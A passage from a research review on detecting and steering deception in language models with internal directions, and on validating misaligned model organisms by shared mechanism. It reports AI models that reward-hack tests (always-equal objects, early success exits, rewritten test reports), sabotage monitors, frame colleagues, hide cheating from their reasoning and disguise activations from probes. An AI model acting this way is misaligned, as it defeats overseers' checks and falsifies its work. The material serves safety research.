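| Instructed, last prompt token | 1.3 | 84.8 | 17.4 | 75.5 |
| Instructed, answer tokens | 2.0 | 41.0 | 26.3 | 70.6 |
| Spontaneous, last prompt token | 3.6 | 45.9 | 14.0 | 87.8 |
| Spontaneous, answer tokens | 20.4 | 40.8 | 55.2 | 77.8 |
| Six random directions | 4.1 to 10.5 | 3.9 to 7.3 | 44.7 to 59.9 | 37.1 to 51.7 |

The direction from the last prompt token worked better than the matching direction from the answer tokens in all eight comparisons. Steering toward honesty with the spontaneous direction from the answer tokens made the model fabricate more.

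For spontaneous deception, the best steering direction came from the last prompt token, but detection worked far better on the answer tokens. A probe on the answer tokens had a balanced accuracy of 0.934. On the last prompt token, balanced accuracy was 0.530, barely better than chance, and AUC was 0.604.

A direction that detects lies poorly may still influence whether the model lies. Before the model starts to answer, whether it will lie may still be undecided, so a probe has little to detect. But the activations on examples that end in a lie may be shifted slightly in a direction that makes lying more likely. Averaging over many examples can reveal this shift even if it is too small to classify any one of them. If the probe's scores are normally distributed, an AUC of 0.604 means that the average scores for lies and honest answers are only about 0.37 standard deviations apart.

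The results come from one model, and the test of suppressing fabrication was small because the model seldom fabricated without steering. In the scenarios where it did, steering with the instructed direction made the model honest 97% of the time, and steering with the spontaneous direction did so 86% of the time. Random directions made it honest 35% of the time, so about a third of the effect does not depend on a specific direction.

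### Knowing that something doesn't exist

A feature can detect lying without controlling it. Suppose an activation has two numbers, x and y, and the model's later layers use only x to determine whether the model lies. Before a lie, x is 1 higher on average, but it also varies for other reasons, with a standard deviation of 2.7. The average of y is only 0.5 higher, but its standard deviation is 0.1. A probe on y would have an AUC of almost 1, yet steering along y would not change whether the model lies. Steering along x would, even though a probe on x would have an AUC of only about 0.60.

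*Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues, 2026) tested Gemma 2 2B on questions about things that don't exist, such as the capital of the invented country Norlandia. The model made up an answer about 70% of the time. Yet from layer 5 onward, a linear classifier on its activations separated 50 such questions from 50 about real things with an AUC of 1.000, even when tested on questions left out of its training. The classifier may only have detected that invented names look odd, but one attention head also separated obscure real things from famous ones almost perfectly (0.993).

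To find a direction that controls refusal, they used the model's output weights, which determine how activations turn into words. They averaged the weights for words that begin a refusal, such as "No" and "cannot", and subtracted the average for words that begin a confident answer, such as "The" and "Yes". This refusal direction had a cosine similarity of 0.12 with a detection direction built from output weights in the same way, and −0.06 with the mean difference between invented and real things, where chance is about 0.02. Steering with that mean difference made the model refuse *less*, even though it separated the questions perfectly. As a detector, the refusal direction had an AUC of only about 0.7.

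"Failed control" slightly overstates the result, because steering with the detection direction built from output weights cut invented answers from about 70% to 40%. Galeone and colleagues also rotated this direction 15 degrees toward the refusal direction. On a harder set of questions about plausible-sounding inventions, the rotated direction raised refusals from 13% to 60% and wrongly affected one answer among 55 real questions, but they compared it only with no steering. In a preliminary test on 20 invented questions, the model refused 90% of the time with the rotated direction and 85% with the original, so the rotation may have added very little.

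Galeone and colleagues tested whether the angle between a detection direction and the direction used for steering predicts whether steering will work, and concluded that it does not. Two directions that both detect invented things almost perfectly can be nearly perpendicular (cosine similarity 0.11), so there is no single detection direction to measure from. Llama-3.2-1B, with a similar angle between detection and refusal, refused every question about invented things without any steering.

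In one case, a single direction both detected and controlled a behavior. It separated prompts that led Gemma to wrap data in formatting marks from prompts that didn't, and adding it removed the marks every time. Choosing a format may be a simple decision about the next token, while declining to answer requires the model to use information it has.

### How the gap varies

Sadeghi and Becker also measured the gap between detection and control for truthfulness and sentiment. The best probes for truthfulness, with AUCs of 0.96 to 0.98, shifted the model's preference for true answers only 21% to 64% as much as the mean difference did. For sentiment, the best probes steered about as well as the mean difference. So a probe that detects well can also steer well, but its detection score isn't enough to tell whether it does.

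The gap between detecting a behavior and controlling it also appears outside deception. *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (2026) compares two probes from the same layer that predicted 79.5% and 79.2% of the variation in their traits. Steering with one made the model more eager to use tools, while steering with the other, meant to control its attitude to risk, only suppressed behavior. In *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best* (2026), the best layers for probing and for steering were 7 to 10 layers apart in each of three models. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026), probes predicted how a model's reasoning would behave, but steering with any single direction failed to change the type of behavior in 11,556 generated answers. One of the three types had too few examples for a firm conclusion. Wang and colleagues had also found that how much a latent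 rose during fine-tuning was a poor guide to its steering effect.

### A persona direction that steers but doesn't detect

Al Zami and colleagues found the opposite case, a persona direction that can be used to control deception but detects it only weakly. They had models play deceptive and honest roles and took the mean difference between the two groups as the direction. They then looked at replies from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct that consisted of exactly the words "I do not know the answer." The model did know the answer in 78 of these replies and did not know it in 112.

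Three versions of the persona direction had AUCs of 0.712 to 0.721 on these replies, below the 0.733 that random directions reached at the upper end of their usual range. On a broader set of replies, a version built from roles that feign ignorance flagged 88% of the lies and 95% of the honest denials. It was responding to the wording of a denial, whether or not the denial was true. A direction for knowledge did better on the identical replies, with an AUC of 0.793. Al Zami and colleagues built it by contrasting questions the model could answer with questions nobody could, each followed by the same denial. The pattern differed in other models, and in Mistral-Small-3.1-24B one persona direction beat the random range.

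They also steered Llama through 27 scenarios in which it had a reason to hide an unfavorable fact. Adding the persona direction cut the average disclosure score from 0.48 to 0.20, where 1 means the model revealed the fact. A probe trained on honest and dishonest instructions had ranked the model's false denials with an AUC of 0.936, but steering with its direction lowered the disclosure score by 0.09, an effect too small to distinguish from zero.

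The steering test was small, with one answer per scenario and a single AI reader scoring the answers. The steered model also began to speak like the deceptive characters, so the direction may work partly by changing how the model speaks. The persona direction did change how much the model hid, but it couldn't show whether a particular "I do not know" was a lie.

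## What internal features can show about a misaligned model organism

A direction that only detects lies can be useful to an auditor, but researchers who build model organisms need more from a feature. They test safety methods on a model they misaligned on purpose, and they want to know whether those methods would also work on a model that became misaligned unintentionally.

Similar behavior is weak evidence that two models are misaligned for the same reason. Both might recommend robbing a bank, one because fine-tuning strengthened a villainous character and the other because fine-tuning damaged its general abilities, including its ability to recognize a bad idea. Suppressing the villainous character would help only the first model.

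A mechanism found in flies has a fair chance of existing in people too, because both inherited many genes from a common ancestor. Two fine-tuned copies of one pre-trained model also have a common ancestor, and the persona account is a claim about what they inherited from it. This makes a shared mechanism plausible, but researchers still have to test whether it exists.

Some model organisms are useful even if they don't share a mechanism with real misaligned models. The post *Three types of model organism* distinguishes organisms that show how a failure could arise in realistic training, organisms in which researchers install the failure directly, and worst-case organisms, which make a safety problem as hard as possible. One worst-case example is a model that hides an ability unless the prompt contains a password. It is useful to know whether a safety method can handle such a model, even if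 no real model works the same way. The mechanism matters when researchers use an organism to learn how real misalignment arises or how to remove it.

### Evidence for a shared cause

Validating an organism by its mechanism means showing that it misbehaves for the same internal reason as a model that became misaligned in ordinary training. The evidence builds up in this order:

1. The same feature is more active in both misaligned models than in matched models that stayed aligned.
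2. Changing the feature changes the misbehavior in both models.
3. Similar changes to random or unrelated directions make little difference.
4. The result holds for other training data and other training runs.

Haseeb and Tahir come close to completing this list for three organisms. The organisms' top five attention heads overlapped, their rankings of all 368 heads were correlated (0.46 to 0.60), and restoring the chosen heads reduced misalignment more than restoring any of ten random sets did. But all three organisms were made by training the same base model on harmful advice. The study is good evidence that organisms can resemble one another, but it doesn't show whether any of them resembles a model that became misaligned by accident.

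### A hypothetical organism

Suppose a team fine-tunes an open model on bad medical advice, and the resulting organism gives misaligned answers 25% of the time. By comparing it with a copy trained on good advice, the team finds a direction that seems to represent a reckless character. The team wants to understand another copy of the model, which learned to cheat on programming tasks during reinforcement learning and now sabotages monitoring software in 30% of tests. The team chooses the direction before looking at the cheating model, because otherwise it could search through thousands of directions for one that happens to fit both models.

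The team first measures how active the direction is on neutral questions. It is much more active in the organism than in the good-advice copy, and it is also more active in the cheating model than in a copy trained on the same programming tasks with the loopholes closed. If the cheating model had shown no increase, the team should have measured again during the sabotage itself, since Dubiński and colleagues found models that misbehave only on certain prompts. If there had still been no increase, that would have refuted the claim that this feature is the shared cause, although the two models might share a different one.

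An increase could also have an innocent explanation. Gupta and colleagues tested two published deception probes on honest answers that had the look of deception, such as sarcasm, wrong answers given openly as a game, and a deceptive line that the user had asked the model to translate. The probes often flagged them as deceptive. So the team has to intervene, and it gets these results:

| Direction ablated | Organism: misaligned answers | Cheating model: sabotage |
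|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 30% |
| Reckless character | 5% | 24% |
| Random | 25% | 29% |
| Formal writing style | 24% | 29% |

The share of the misbehavior that depends on a direction is

share = (rate before ablation − rate after) ÷ rate before,

which is 80% for the organism and 20% for the cheating model. With 800 independent tests per condition, a fall from 30% to 24% would probably not be chance, so the two models do share something. But a safety method that worked by suppressing the reckless character would look excellent on the organism and do little for the cheating model. This is a fatal failure for anyone who built the organism to test such methods.

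This problem may not rule out other uses of the organism. When Nadaf ablated his persona subspace after training, he removed only about a third of the misalignment, but ablating it throughout training prevented the misalignment completely. The team should therefore repeat the cheating model's reinforcement learning with the direction ablated. If the sabotage never appeared, the organism would be a reasonable model of how misalignment begins, though a poor one for testing ways to remove it afterwards.

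The last two rows of the table are the controls. If ablating the style direction had reduced the sabotage as much as ablating the reckless one, the team would have no evidence for a shared cause, although one might still exist. The random direction is too easy a control to rely on alone, because almost anything taken from real text looks significant next to it. Nadaf computed the first weight update that fine-tuning on various texts would make, and compared it with the weight change that most favors misaligned answers to unrelated questions. The cosine similarity was 0.0192 for insecure code and 0.0233 for harmless chat, but about 0.000003 for a random update. The team should also check that the ablated model can still program, because a model that can't write code can't sabotage monitoring software.

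Finally, the team changes the training data. If the direction has no effect on an organism trained on insecure code, the claim narrows to organisms trained on advice, which may be acceptable. It would be much worse if the direction had no effect on a second cheating model that differed from the first only in its random seed, because the original match would then look like luck. The worst outcome would be for the team to develop a harmful treatment from studying the organism. Li and colleagues saw this kind of harm when they removed an insecure-code direction from a medical-advice model and its misalignment rate more than tripled.

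### Traces that narrow fine-tuning leaves

An organism's features may also stand out for a reason unrelated to misalignment. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) studied 33 organisms built from seven models. Only six of the organisms were trained on harmful advice, and most of the others had learned false facts or a secret word.

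In one study, researchers ran each model organism and its original model on the first five tokens of 10,000 passages of ordinary web text and averaged the difference in activations. They used a standard method to translate this difference into words, and also added the difference to the organism's activations while it answered simple requests. The web text was unrelated to the training data, but the difference still revealed the subject of the training. Depending on the model and the type of organism, 20% to 80% of the top words were related to the training. When the researchers added the difference to an organism trained on risky financial advice and asked it for a joke about a barista and a physicist, it recommended high-growth stocks.

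They then asked an AI agent to work out what each organism had been trained to do. With the traces and five questions to the models, the agent identified at least the broad aim for 91% of the organisms. Without the traces, it did so for 39%, even with 50 questions.

Minder and colleagues think the traces are a form of overfitting. If every training example is about baking, the model can reduce its loss by representing baking all the time. They tested this by replacing the organism's activation along the trace with the original model's. Predictions on the training data got worse in all three models, and predictions on ordinary text improved in two. Broad fine-tuning of the kind that turns a pre-trained model into a chat assistant left little or no trace.

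Ordinary training is broad, so a method that finds the bad character in an organism within minutes may be relying on a signal that a model misaligned by accident wouldn't have. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI acknowledge a similar limit to their search for the toxic persona latent. They knew what misbehavior to look for, and they expected it to be among the most conspicuous changes because their training data was so narrow.

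Mixing unrelated text into the training data weakens the traces. Adding one unrelated document for every ten training documents made a clear difference, and with equal amounts the agent usually failed. In one small Llama model, however, the mixture also made the false facts harder to teach. In *How to Train Your Model Organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) advise against adding chat data indiscriminately because it coincided with worse conversation and less natural reasoning in some of the organisms they examined. Minder and colleagues mixed in web text rather than chat data, so the two recommendations are compatible.

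Wang, Bau and Wallace suggest two other remedies. One is to train on pairs of preferred and rejected answers instead of single examples to copy. The other is to average the organism's weights with those of the original model,

W = (1 − q) W₀ + q W₁,

where W₀ are the original weights, W₁ are the organism's, and q is between 0 and 1. A smaller q makes the model more like the original but weakens the behavior that the organism exists to show.

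A damaged organism can also make a method look worse than it is. Among 19 small organisms built for *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026), each of which had learned a harmless quirk, a tool that reads activations as words found the quirk more easily in those that had kept more of their general knowledge (a correlation of 0.76). Researchers had rarely checked for such damage. All 11 earlier studies that Wang, Bau and Wallace reviewed measured whether the organism showed the intended behavior, but only one fully reported whether the organism's activations looked natural, and none fully reported how well it could still hold a conversation.

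"Natural" here means similar to the original model. This is a sensible test for conspicuous flaws, but it doesn't measure similarity to a model that became misaligned in ordinary training. An organism could pass by hardly changing, and a model that has been through long reinforcement learning may have moved far from its original state.

### Misalignment from cheating in training

The best-known candidate for realistic misalignment comes from reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score in reinforcement learning by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task. *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), by Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, reported that models which learned to cheat in the company's own programming environments also showed misaligned behavior on unrelated tests.

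The models learned about three ways to cheat, either from the prompt or from invented documents added to their training text. The cheats were to return an object that compares as equal to any expected answer, to end the program with a success code before the tests run, and to rewrite the test report so that every test passes.

Outside researchers can't look for a shared feature in these models because Anthropic doesn't release Claude's weights. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, therefore recreates the experiment using open models with 7 billion to 120 billion parameters. The models learned to cheat fairly consistently but became broadly misaligned much less consistently. The model from the run with the highest average misalignment framed a colleague in 71% of the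 tests that offered the chance, but it disrupted a monitor in only 3% and gave misaligned answers to Betley and colleagues' questions 4.4% of the time. This looks different from the advice-trained organisms, which often give misaligned answers to those questions more than 20% of the time, although Golechha and colleagues used a stricter judge.

They argue that if an organism's training closely resembles that of the model it stands for, their internal representations should roughly match. This is a reasonable expectation, but validation by mechanism is supposed to test it. Their own results suggest that the training has to match quite closely. In two of their four models, the invented documents raised misalignment before any reinforcement learning, an effect MacDiarmid and colleagues had not seen. In some runs, a penalty for drifting from the original model seemed to make the model hide its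 cheating from its written reasoning, and those runs showed less misalignment.

The closest test of one feature in both settings is in an appendix to the OpenAI study. Besides the version of GPT-4o that had learned to cheat from written examples, Wang and colleagues examined a model from the o3-mini family that had learned to cheat about 80% of the time during reinforcement learning. Both scored 0% on the main misalignment test, but they sabotaged oversight or confidently answered questions that required tools they didn't have more often than matched models that did not cheat.

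The toxic persona latent was more active in the cheating GPT-4o. However, Wang and colleagues tested only the behavior of the model that learned to cheat through reinforcement learning, so the latent connects only two models, both of which they fine-tuned on synthetic data.

Their steering results also suggest that a shared feature would explain only part of the misbehavior. Adding the toxic persona latent to the original GPT-4o increased two of the three bad behaviors they measured, oversight sabotage and made-up facts, but not false claims about tools. They also searched the cheating GPT-4o separately and found one latent related to deception and one related to descriptions of crimes. Adding either of these to the original GPT-4o increased all three behaviors.

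In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5-Coder-14B on programming tasks with the same three loopholes. By the end of training, the model cheated on about 65% of the tasks. They then found directions for three abilities: judging whether a solution is correct, predicting whether the flawed tests will accept it, and working out how to exploit the difference. Ablating all three directions reduced cheating and left most of the model's programming ability intact.

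These features concern tests and loopholes and have no obvious connection to a villainous character. If they are typical of reward hacking, a model trained on bad medical advice may be the wrong model organism for studying it. Beigi and colleagues built the loopholes deliberately, so their model is also a model organism, though its training was more realistic.

In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering*, Meek, Cox and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3.5-27B, which nobody had deliberately misaligned. They recorded it working on 103 programming tasks with deliberately wrong tests that it could pass only by cheating. It cheated on 42 of them. They built a direction from the difference between the model's activations in passages where it planned to cheat and passages where it declined to. Limiting how far activations could move along this direction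 reduced cheating without a large loss of ability, and the effect carried over to tasks other than programming.

This allows a more direct comparison. A researcher could train another copy of Qwen3.5-27B to cheat, as a model organism, then measure Meek and colleagues' direction in it and apply the same limit. If the limit reduced cheating in the original model but not in the organism, the organism would be cheating for a different reason.

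The cause of misalignment in a model already in use can be hard to find, and so hard to compare with the cause in a model organism. Anthropic investigated cybersecurity incidents involving its own models in 2026 and reported that it "could not identify a single root cause". If there are several causes, one model organism may represent only some of them.

### How much evidence a claim needs

Gupta and colleagues think that many claims about misaligned models go beyond the evidence. They distinguish three kinds of claim. A behavioral claim describes what a model does under stated conditions. A functional claim describes consequences, for example that a model's false answers mislead people. A causal-mechanistic claim explains why the behavior occurs, and it requires interventions and tests of other explanations. The claim that a model organism and a real model share a cause is causal-mechanistic.

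Their example of good practice is a 2024 study by Andy Arditi and colleagues, who found a direction for refusal in the activations of several open models. Ablating it stopped the models from refusing harmful requests, and their scores on general ability tests stayed close to normal.

One objection is that such standards could delay action against serious risks. Governments were slow to regulate tobacco and fossil fuels partly because opponents kept asking for more evidence. Gupta and colleagues reply that behavioral evidence can already justify monitoring, outside evaluation and incident reporting. They oppose describing an uncertain result as settled, but they accept exploratory studies as long as researchers label them as such.

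A developer can check a model for cheating without knowing why it cheats. Access is a harder problem, because the tests for a shared cause require the weights of a model that became misaligned by accident, and often only its developer has them. Outside researchers can still make careful behavioral claims about organisms, but they will often have to leave the question of a shared cause to the companies that developed the models.

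### Uses that don't require a shared cause

A feature can also be useful as an early warning or a source of hypotheses, even if it is no simpler than the behavior. Some geneticists took a similar position when they kept using endophenotypes after the hope of simple genetics had faded.

An early-warning signal only has to rise before the misbehavior does and stay low otherwise. The toxic persona latent rose before misaligned answers appeared, and Beigi and colleagues found something similar in reinforcement learning. At points during training, they asked their model whether a given solution was correct, whether the tests would accept it, and why. Scores on these questions predicted later cheating even while cheating was still rare. When they switched to a correct reward, the cheating largely stopped, so the model would have looked repaired from its cheating rate alone. But the scores stayed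 high, and cheating quickly returned once the flawed reward was back.

This warning tracks three abilities to predict one behavior, so it is hardly simpler than what it predicts. It is still valuable to developers because it comes earlier. Anthropic, for example, says its pre-release audits did not lead it to expect misalignment as severe as it later found.

Features can also suggest what to test next. Wang and colleagues repeated the ranking step of their search using only the fine-tuning data, without the questions designed to bring out misalignment. The toxic persona latent and three sarcastic ones were still among the 100 latents whose activation rose most. Someone reading descriptions of those latents could have guessed that the model might behave like a villain and written questions to test the guess. A wrong guess would do little harm, because the model's answers would show whether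 it was right.

Both uses depend on the feature keeping the same meaning. If developers train a model to keep a warning feature low, the model may learn to misbehave without activating it. Meek and colleagues cite evidence that models can learn to disguise their activations in this way, and therefore use their direction only while the model is running, never as a training signal.
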